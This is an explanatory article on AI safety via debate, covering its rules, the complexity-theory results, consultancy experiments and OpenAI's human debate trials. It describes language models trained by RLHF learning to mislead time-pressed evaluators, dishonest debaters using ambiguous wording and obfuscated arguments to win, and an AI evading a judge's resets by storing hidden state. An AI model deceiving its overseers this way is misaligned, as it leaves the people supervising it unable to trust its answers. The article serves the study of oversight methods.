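# AI safety via debate: how it works, whether it helps human judges, and whether it can give an AI consistent values

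## The problem debate addresses and how the game works

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems to answer questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question. A human judge, who doesn't need to know the subject, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each debater only for winning. The researchers hoped that the best way to win would be to tell the truth. Debate is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot check directly.

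### Training from human feedback

Developers usually steer language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe its three stages in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. First, people rate a model's outputs. Then a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Finally, developers adjust the first model so that its outputs earn high scores from the reward model. This process measures whether a person, often short of time, would think an output is correct, rather than whether it is. The difference hardly matters while people can tell good work from bad. Once they cannot, the training teaches models merely to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

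The size of this effect in practice is disputed. Wen and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and gave human evaluators three minutes to check each answer. In one version of the experiment, the evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the training and 70.2% after it, while the model's real accuracy barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), argue that bugs may explain much of this. The code had cut the stories so short that the model usually could not have found the right answer, and the reward model never saw the stories. When they fixed these bugs and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the original settings, without the human evaluators. They agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive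 to mislead, but how strong that incentive is in ordinary training is not known. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who review only the outputs of AI agents still do not reliably catch their errors.

Irving and colleagues motivate debate by sorting tasks by what a person can do with them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and a system can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In harder tasks, an answer can look right but contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may itself be wrong, in which case somebody has to point out the flaw in the criticism, and so on.

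In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that this regress had long struck him as "ridiculous epicycles". He changed his mind because of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. If each new layer's job is to find fault with the layer before, the whole stack reduces to a contest between two players, and machine learning had just proved very good at such contests.

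### The rules

In its simplest form the game has five parts.

1. Both debaters receive a question, with whatever material goes with it. One example is "Should we interview Eve?", accompanied by Eve's CV.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript (the question, both answers and all the statements) and gives a verdict, which names the winner.
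5. One debater wins exactly what the other loses.

The last rule makes the game zero-sum. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the judge picks the first debater with probability p, then the first debater's expected reward is 2p − 1 and the second's is 1 − 2p, which sum to zero. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty for such a rule to use, and two debaters who could both be rewarded might agree to tell matching lies. Under the zero-sum rule, each debater gains by exposing the other's lies.

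The judge follows a simple instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Without the word "useful", a debater could win with a truism. The debaters may give the same answer in step 2, so unlike an advocate in court, neither has to defend a bad case. They can compete over who supports a good answer better.

Developers train the model through self-play, in which it repeatedly debates a copy of itself and learns from the verdicts. Because the two are equally skilled, the model can win some debates early on and faces stronger opposition as it improves. Self-play also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which the method requires because a much stronger debater could tell lies that a weaker one couldn't refute. Human time is expensive, so people judge only a sample of the debates, and a separate model learns to predict their verdicts and judges the rest. Developers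 can test this second model by showing it and a person the same debate and comparing their verdicts.

After training, the debate is optional. A user can ask a question and stop at the answer from step 2, on the theory that a system trained to win debates opens with an answer it could defend. Debate can also handle answers too long for anyone to read. In the interview, Irving gave the example of a 300-page book with one malicious argument hidden in the middle. Each debater writes a book, they debate which is better, and the opponent only needs to point to the bad passage.

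### The holiday example

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Their debaters are Alice and Bob.

Alice first suggests Alaska. The judge learns little from this answer alone, because there may be a better place that nobody has mentioned. Bob then suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the game could end here. Bob could beat any suggestion short of the best by naming a better one, so Alice's only safe opening would be the best destination.

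But Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had forgotten. Alaska now looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate has reduced a comparison between two places with many merits and drawbacks to the question of how long a passport office takes, which the judge can look up.

The debate stops when one debater resigns, expecting that no further statement would change the judge's mind. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure after Bob's first move, and again after Alice's second, and would have been missing something both times.

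The debate leaves out many considerations, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. Debaters also can't change their answers. If Alice responded to the suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Alice would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. "AI safety via debate" acknowledges that this would be unnatural in a conversation between people, who expect to learn from each other as they talk. The reason it gives is that the full case for any answer is a tree, with every point branching into all the possible replies. That tree is far too big to show to a person, so a debate follows a single branch from top to bottom.

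One branch can be enough because of how the debaters choose it. Training rewards Alice only for winning, so Alice should raise the most damaging objection to Bali that Alice can find. If that objection fails, the judge has grounds to think that weaker ones would have failed too. The passport rule settles the holiday question only through this inference, which is no more reliable than the debaters. If Bali is in the middle of its rainy season and Alice overlooks it, Bob wins and the traveller has a wet holiday. Irving gave a starker case in the interview. If the world contains exactly one black swan, a debater can safely deny that there are any unless the opponent can find it.

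### The comparison with Go

The image of a tree and a single branch comes from Go. A novice who is shown a position and a move proposed by AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, cannot tell whether the move is good without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero. But a second copy of the program can reply, and the two copies can play to the end of the game, where the novice only has to count the score. The right first move depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, but one game between strong players, a single branch of that tree, is evidence about which move was right.

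Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as their own method with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. This gave them confidence that self-play could train debaters well beyond human ability, and a mathematical result in the same paper, about perfect debaters and an error-free judge, supports the same conclusion. But Go provides no evidence about how well a person would judge a debate. The rules of Go score every board correctly, however the players arrived at it, while a person reading a debate may misunderstand a statement or prefer the more fluent side. Strong debaters will therefore make whatever arguments persuade the judge, even if those arguments aren't good ones.

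### The central bet

Whether debaters win over the judge by telling the truth depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

The best intuition for debate comes from a simple version that the researchers played among themselves. Two players can see a photograph and the judge cannot. One truthfully says that it shows a cat, the other has to claim that it shows a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player says that the centre of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar cannot agree, so he claims that it is a blade of grass in front of the dog. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every lie has to fit the facts around it, and so does each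 further lie told to defend it, while the honest player only has to describe the picture. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that the honest player tended to win, even though the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a chance. These games were informal, and no count of the results was published.

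*AI safety via debate* sets out three further hopes for what happens if this bet is correct. The first is that at a Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own), both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that self-play would get close to such an equilibrium. The third is that the resulting system would be about as capable as one trained with no safety measures, so developers would have little reason to avoid the method. None of these follows automatically. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists as separate claims that a system has become good at the game and that being good at the game makes it mostly honest.

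Debate's central bet is different from the weaker, more familiar claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls a version of this weaker claim fundamental to every scheme in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. Irving gives the example that he is bad at gymnastics but can recognize a graceful flip. Debate also needs the weaker claim for practical reasons, because if judging debates is easier than debating, the model that stands in for the human judge can be less capable than the debaters and can learn from fewer examples. If judging is not easier, Irving sees a bootstrapping problem, since developers would have to build a trustworthy judge of human-level ability before they could train any debaters.

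The weaker claim can hold even where the bet fails. For example, a lie may take one sentence to state and forty to refute. If the limit is ten, the judge rules for the liar, even if they could have followed all forty. In the interview, Irving described a milder problem from a trial debate about quantum computing. He was arguing for the true answer before a judge who had some technical background but did not know the field. Early on, the judge misunderstood how he had framed the question. Nobody noticed, and the honest side's case was harder to make from then on. Irving concluded that judges should be able to speak during a debate, although revealing more to the debaters also gives a dishonest one more to exploit.

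### What experiments compare debate with

Eight years after debate was proposed, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the evidence for it as primarily theoretical, with limited testing at scale. That is fair for the training of powerful systems, but smaller experiments exist. Many of them compare debate with consultancy, an alternative that Michael and colleagues introduced.

In consultancy, a single consultant (an AI, or a human expert playing its part) argues to the judge for one randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge may ask questions, but nobody argues the other side. Experimenters give the judge equal amounts of argument in consultancy and debate. Khan and colleagues, for example, allowed a consultant 300 words a turn and each of two debaters 150. If judges then do better with debate, the likely reason is that they heard from an opponent.

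Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training from human feedback. In both, a person who lacks the relevant knowledge hears from one expert who may be unreliable. Consultancy is worse because a consultant arguing for the wrong answer misleads the person on purpose, while an ordinary model misleads people only if its training happened to push it that way.

This makes consultancy a sensible stress test, but also a baseline that is fairly easy for debate to beat. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time, while someone who always believes an ordinary assistant with 90% accuracy will be right 90% of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. They add two others: direct answering, in which the judge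 gets no help, and open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend, as an ordinary assistant would. A finding that debate beats consultancy therefore shows that an opponent helps when the adviser is as likely to be wrong as right, but it doesn't show whether a judge would do even better without debate or consultancy.

The debates in these experiments also depart from the 2018 rules. Researchers usually assign the two answers, so one debater has to argue for a false one. They often instruct existing language models to debate instead of training them on judges' verdicts. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their study gives no direct evidence about debate as a training method, which is the use its inventors intended.

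### Multi-agent debate

A second, larger body of research uses the word "debate" for a different method, multi-agent debate, in which several language models exchange answers and criticisms to reach a better answer together. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of it, covering 151 designs, and found no agreed definition. In an early and influential definition, the models debate over several rounds "to arrive at a common final answer". The group decides the answer in 52.3% of the designs, typically by majority vote. A designated judge decides in 39.1%, and the rest mix the two or do something else.

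The two kinds of research differ in purpose. As those figures show, the presence of a judge does not distinguish them. Motger and colleagues counted a design as multi-agent debate only if the models discuss a shared task collaboratively, and they excluded any debate with human participants. Irving and colleagues set two systems against each other because they trust neither, and they assume a judge who knows less than both. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction between their interest in weak judges and work that uses debate to improve a model's own answers.

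The confusion is common enough to have reached a headline. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* is mostly about debaters who try to convince a judge and have no reason to converge, though the article itself notes the difference. The distinction matters when reading the evidence. If five models that discuss a problem get more sums right than one model alone, that is useful to know, but it is almost no evidence of whether a layman can catch an expert system in a lie.

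### What the proposal promised about values

The inventors of debate wanted it to do more than answer factual questions correctly. OpenAI hoped that debaters would produce "value-aligned behavior far beyond the capabilities of the human judge". Irving told the Future of Life Institute that debate was meant to approximate the conclusion a person would reach after thinking about a question very carefully for a very long time, a conclusion "free of inconsistencies". Philosophers call that state reflective equilibrium. Neither the paper nor the blog post claimed to have shown that debate reaches this state, and both left value-laden questions, on which the judge may be biased, to later experiments.

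This hope raises two questions. The first is whether a single debate leads the judge to the true or best answer. The second is whether the answers from many debates are consistent with each other. Suppose one debate ends with the verdict that an employer must never read its staff's private messages, and another, a month later, with the verdict that it should read them to stop a leak. The better-argued side may have won both times, but an AI system that has learned from both debates still has no settled view about privacy. The rules don't prevent this. "Each debate is an independent game," Irving and colleagues write. They allow that debaters could draw on information from past debates, but add that this would not change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum. A debater's reward depends only on the verdict in the current debate, so the debater loses nothing by contradicting an earlier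 verdict unless the opponent points it out and the judge cares.

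## What has been proved about debate with perfect play

If a computer program replaces the human judge and both debaters play perfectly, researchers can prove which questions a debate can answer correctly. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018 using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or storage a computer needs to solve them. Later researchers have removed some, but not all, of their assumptions.

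### P, NP and PSPACE

A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists use this as a rough definition of "feasible". Exponential functions such as 2ⁿ eventually grow much faster. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, solving a very large sudoku may take a long time, but checking a completed grid is quick. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of working space, however long it runs. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. There are too many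 possible games to list, but a program can explore them one at a time and reuse the same space for each.

Every question in P is also in NP, and every question in NP is also in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe each class is larger than the one before. The case for debate in this model relies on that belief, because if P equaled PSPACE, the judge could answer all these questions alone.

### The 2018 theorem

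Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, and they give the debaters unlimited computing power. The questions H can settle depend on how many statements the debaters make. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
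| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The second row is ordinary human feedback, where one AI system shows its work and the judge checks it. Debate begins in the third row, where an opponent replies.

A small example shows how the reply helps. Take the claim that there is a digit x from 1 to 9 such that, for every digit y from 1 to 9, x × y does not end in 1. Alice defends the claim by choosing x, and Bob then attacks it by choosing y. The judge multiplies the two digits and checks whether the product ends in 1. If Alice picks 3, Bob answers 7, the product is 21, and Alice loses. If Alice picks 2, Bob has no winning reply, because every multiple of 2 is even. So the claim is true, and Alice can always win by picking 2.

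If x must instead be 1, 3, 7 or 9, Bob can answer with 1, 7, 3 or 9 respectively, so the claim is false and Bob can always win. The first version of the claim covers 81 products, but with perfect play the side that is right wins even though the judge works out only one of them, the last line of the game.

Longer debates alternate in the same way, and Irving and colleagues prove that polynomially many statements are enough for every question in PSPACE. Their proof uses a textbook theorem to turn any PSPACE question into a formula of this alternating kind. Playing the debate is then the same as working out whether the formula is true.

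Their example of counting prime numbers looks more like an argument. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot do the whole count. So Alice has to split the claim in two, say four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first part is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now says that there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again challenges the second part. Two more splits leave Alice claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but at least one part of each split would still have been false, and Bob could have challenged that part. A debate about the number of primes below 2³⁰⁰ would take only 300 such rounds.

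Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only", because they do not expect any real system to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem gave them hope that the models' ability, rather than the judge's ability to supervise them, would limit what debate can do.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies heavily on the debaters having unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of Alice's claim is false, which requires counting primes. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers of n binary digits. When n is 300, that is 2¹⁵⁰ steps, more than any computer could carry out.

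The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about the last line and that the debaters play perfectly. It guarantees that the honest side has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that, in practice, the two models must have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them must argue for the truth. If both defend the same falsehood, the theorem does not protect the judge from accepting it.

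These assumptions guarantee debate's central hypothesis, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because a debater with unlimited computing power can refute any lie, however much work that takes. To study the hypothesis, researchers had to limit the honest debater's computing power.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 scheme, an honest debater might have to simulate a computation for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead requires the honest side to have a strategy that takes only polynomially many steps and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must also do much less work than either debater. Debate that meets both requirements is called "doubly efficient".

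They achieve this by covering fewer questions. Suppose a set of instructions would produce the answer in T steps, where T is polynomial. In their first protocol, Alice states what the computation looks like halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and the two debaters repeat this on that half, as in the prime-counting game, until one step is left for the judge to check. Each honest debater does about T log T work, little more than it takes to solve the problem. The judge's work depends mainly on how much memory the computation uses.

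A second protocol reduces the judge's work further. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that cannot see each other's answers. With a language model, this only requires deleting the earlier messages before asking. The copies have to agree, so Alice cannot change her story to suit each question.

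These protocols model human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. The debaters predict what people would say, using what they have learned in training. When the judge consults the oracle, developers ask real people, so the number of queries determines how much human time is needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. People cannot read every contract in full during training, but under these protocols they would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

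The oracle is also the reason for having two debaters. A theorem called IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE question. But its proof translates the judge's checks into algebra, which requires the code for those checks, and nobody has the code for human judgement. Chen and colleagues point out that the single-system theorem fails once the computation can query a black box, while the 2018 theorem about debate still holds.

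People also disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle give random answers. In their example, a researcher asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

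This version needs a further condition, because many small errors in such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. If the probabilities of people's answers all shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K × δ, for some number K. The number of human judgements then grows with K², but not with the length of the task. Any procedure of T steps meets the condition if K is about as large as T, but then the debate needs more human judgements than the full procedure. The protocol saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

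When the condition holds, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. The number of human samples required doesn't grow, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the constants printed in the protocol require about 20 million samples of the disputed step. The researchers also verified the theorem, with somewhat different constants, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

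The main restriction is that the question must have an argument that someone with enough patience could check in full by reading it. This covers long contracts and literature reviews, and the AI may devise a plan itself as long as it also writes out a justification that people could check. It excludes the exponentially large trees of argument that the 2018 theorem allowed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that extending debate to those trees raises the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are false but too large for either side to find the flaw.

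### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect in the question and transcript combined. This is not quite the number of human judgements, since one judgement may require reading several pages.

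The questions that a debate can settle with a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, have been proved to be exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the program use extra information of polynomial size, which is fixed for each question length. For any question that an efficient debate can settle, the judge therefore needs to read very little.

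The method applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. Suppose a circuit of m logic gates could carry out the judge's checks. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ m bits, and then the gate's two inputs and its output, for a total of log₂ m + 3 bits.

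The number of queries the debate method needs depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For a question of n = 1 million bits and a circuit of n² gates, it would be 43, which is still tiny. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20, however hard the problem, but that is the base-2 logarithm of a million, which they prove is the minimum when every bit of the question matters. Letting the judge make random choices lowers this minimum by only three queries.

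The debaters again have unlimited power, and the transcript may be enormous even though the judge reads almost none of it. The method also seems hard to apply to a human judge, because Alice has to write out the judge's reasoning gate by gate, which she can do if the judge is a known program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters cannot see how the judge works, and how many queries a debate needs when some of the queries concern human values.

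### When the opponent cannot find the error

In all of these protocols, Bob has to find the false step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol in which Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a topic support some assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If most of them don't, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, with about a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported the assumption, one error would be enough to overturn the conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if the objection is correct.

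Sensitivity is measured by giving each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is just under 4. Bob chooses a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, so he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

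Alice then has to break the chosen sub-claim into smaller ones, and so on for d levels, until a person checks a single small claim. If Alice's original answer was wrong, this process exposes the error with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, and about 190 repetitions would expose a wrong answer 95% of the time. A full check would cover 99³ small claims, or nearly a million.

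Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol for the same problems, offers a weaker guarantee. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. If human judgement is a black box, and every way of breaking up the claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each level, then a judge needs on the order of ρᵈ queries, even with an honest helper and a view of the whole tree of sub-claims. They call the protocol "instance-optimal" because this limit applies to each question, not just the hardest ones.

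But many arguments are sensitive. If all n steps of an argument must be correct, ρ equals n. Li and colleagues reply that people should distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails if any of those judgements is wrong. That is good advice for a review of published papers, but it also rules out the argument that a computer system is secure, where one overlooked hole can leave the system open to attack.

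The judge may not need a second debater if an argument is robust enough to check by random sampling. Chen and colleagues study computations whose answer would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements changed. They show that a single untrusted AI can prove such an answer to a judge who checks about 1/ε randomly chosen judgements, provided the AI cannot break the cryptography involved.

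*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cryptography. The judge resets the AI to a saved state between questions, so its answers cannot depend on what the judge has already asked. This fails if the AI can store information where the reset does not erase it. In a trial where a simple image classifier stood in for human judgement, the judge made a median of about 76 queries, while the largest computation contained 67 million. These methods do not require one of two debaters to be honest. However, without robustness or some other special structure, no efficient method using a single AI works for every computation that consults a black box, so there is still a reason to have an opponent.

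### Checking an answer and learning to give it

These theorems are about checking answers, but debate is a training method. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier theory mostly ignored this difference. Even if a winning strategy exists for the true answer, a model may not be able to learn it from the judge's verdicts.

Lechner and colleagues model debate as a series of questions that arrive one at a time. One debater proposes an answer, the other argues against it, and both see the judge's verdict. The debaters know the range of judges they might face but not which one they have, and nobody tells them the true answer. The researchers count how many wrong answers the first debater proposes.

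They show how training can go wrong in a very small case, with one yes-or-no question and two possible arguments for the first debater. One argument is conclusive, so the judge gives the correct verdict whatever the reply. After the other, the verdict depends entirely on the reply. An opponent who always contradicted the first debater would expose a wrong answer. But suppose developers train the opponent only to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case. In the worst case, the first debater always gives the right answer with the conclusive argument, and the opponent loses whatever it does. By this standard every strategy is equally good, including always conceding. If the opponent always concedes and the first debater happens to start with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, a one-in-four chance, the first debater will win every debate and never correct its answer.

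Lechner and colleagues solve this by counting the opponent's losses only in debates that it could have won. The first debater then gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average, however long training lasts. In another constructed example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even with this correction, while two debaters who cooperate to find the truth are wrong at most once.

They conclude that developers should explore training with cooperative debaters. But their cooperative debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, which the 2018 proposal does not assume of any AI system. The result shows that competition can slow learning, but not how to get debaters that can be trusted to cooperate.

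Wrong verdicts can also do more damage in debate than faulty feedback does in standard online learning. For any number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which cooperative debaters make at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, but k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In standard online learning, the learner sees a correct answer after each round unless the feedback is faulty, and its error rate eventually falls to about the rate of faulty feedback. In debate, the error rate may always stay above the rate of wrong verdicts.

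### What the proofs can show about people

According to Irving, the complexity models of debate assume that some laborious procedure that consults people would give a safe answer if run in full. Debate is a way to get the same answer with less work, so it can be no more reliable than the full procedure. In the caffeine example, if nine raters in ten would miss a flaw in a study, an honest debater has to predict that nine in ten will miss it. The noisy oracle allows for disagreement between people, but it cannot represent a mistake that most of them share, because their answers are the model's standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their 2023 results can be extended to an oracle that gets some questions wrong.

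The models also assume, perhaps wrongly, that AI systems' advantage over the judge is greater computing power. Lechner and colleagues think it more likely that AI systems will have learned facts about the world that people have not. A debater could then rely on evidence that the judge cannot check, and a proof about checking the steps of a computation would not help.

The negative results apply to people more directly, because a protocol that fails with perfect debaters and an error-free judge is unlikely to work with ordinary ones. But Li and colleagues treat human judgement as a black box that could contain anything, so a protocol that exploited regularities in how people judge might do better than their bound.

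Positive guarantees for human judges cannot come from mathematics alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person checking the claims of a single AI. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Both rates have to be supplied for each application, and the second can be measured only by observing people do the checks.

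## Arguments too large to check, and the protocols meant to handle them

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how often dishonest debaters avoided being caught and the rules the team added to stop them. The rules helped, but they exposed a problem the team could not solve. A dishonest debater could build an argument so large that neither side could find the mistake in it.

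### The experiments with human debaters

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In each debate, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

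At first the debaters exchanged free text, and the dishonest ones dodged questions by pretending not to understand them or by asking their own to change the subject. These debates were unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team therefore made debaters set out each argument as two to four short claims. The opponent objected to a claim, the next round dealt only with that objection, and so on until the judge had one narrow dispute to settle.

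Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement increases", and water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which claim the opponent attacked.

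The team's remedy was cross-examination, described in the previous section. The opponent questions separate copies of the debater as it was when it made the disputed statement, and can show the answers to the judge. Because the copies haven't seen the rest of the debate, they can't tell which meaning will be convenient later. If they all give the same meaning, the honest debater can attack whichever claim that meaning makes false. The honest debater can also show the judge any contradiction between their answers.

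Human debaters can't be copied, so they had to imitate copying. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debate went back to where the disputed term first appeared, and the questioner could make different moves from there. In another version, the answer came from a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

### Why cross-examination was not enough

Cross-examination catches debaters who contradict themselves, but it does not help against an argument that is consistent but wrong when nobody knows where the error is.

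Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Without friction, both pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not point to the flaw. Under the team's rules, the judge accepted an argument if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

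In their December 2020 report *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know its conclusion is wrong, but very few of its many steps are false, and neither debater knows which. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

They also give a recipe. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a related statement, A, that seems about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims: "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Alice can then split both claims, choosing the new statements so that a true claim splits into two true claims and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds of splitting, her argument has 1,024 parts,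 and only one is false.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. If Bob challenges a step at random, he finds the error in one of every 1,000 debates on average. Alice wins the rest, so training would nearly always reward her for the false argument. Bob would need nearly 700 debates for an even chance of exposing the error once. The judge could check all 1,000 steps, but Barnes and Christiano point out that debate would then be unnecessary, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and have a model trained to imitate a human look for mistakes.

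The judge can't distrust all arguments of this kind, because honest ones can look the same. Suppose Alice is right and all 1,000 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, though he doesn't know where, which is what an honest Bob would say about the false argument. A judge who accepts every argument without a proven flaw will accept the false one too, and a judge who rejects every argument this long will reject the true one too. Judging the steps one by one does not help much either, because a judge who is 99.9% sure of each step, and whose errors are independent, should be only 37% sure that all 1,000 are true.

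### The factoring example

An easy question can also lead to a hard one. Suppose x is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that x is not prime without finding its factors. But Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor.

If x is 8,633, Bob can try small numbers until he finds that 89 divides it, then challenge the range that contains 89. But Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Nobody has published a practical way to factor numbers like this on ordinary computers, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. The debaters can therefore be certain that x has factors without being able to say which range contains one.

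Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work. Bob could explain to the judge that finding a factor is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so his failure to find one is not evidence that none exists. They think the physics arguments are more dangerous. An expert may distrust an approach because of experience with many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into an argument a layman can check.

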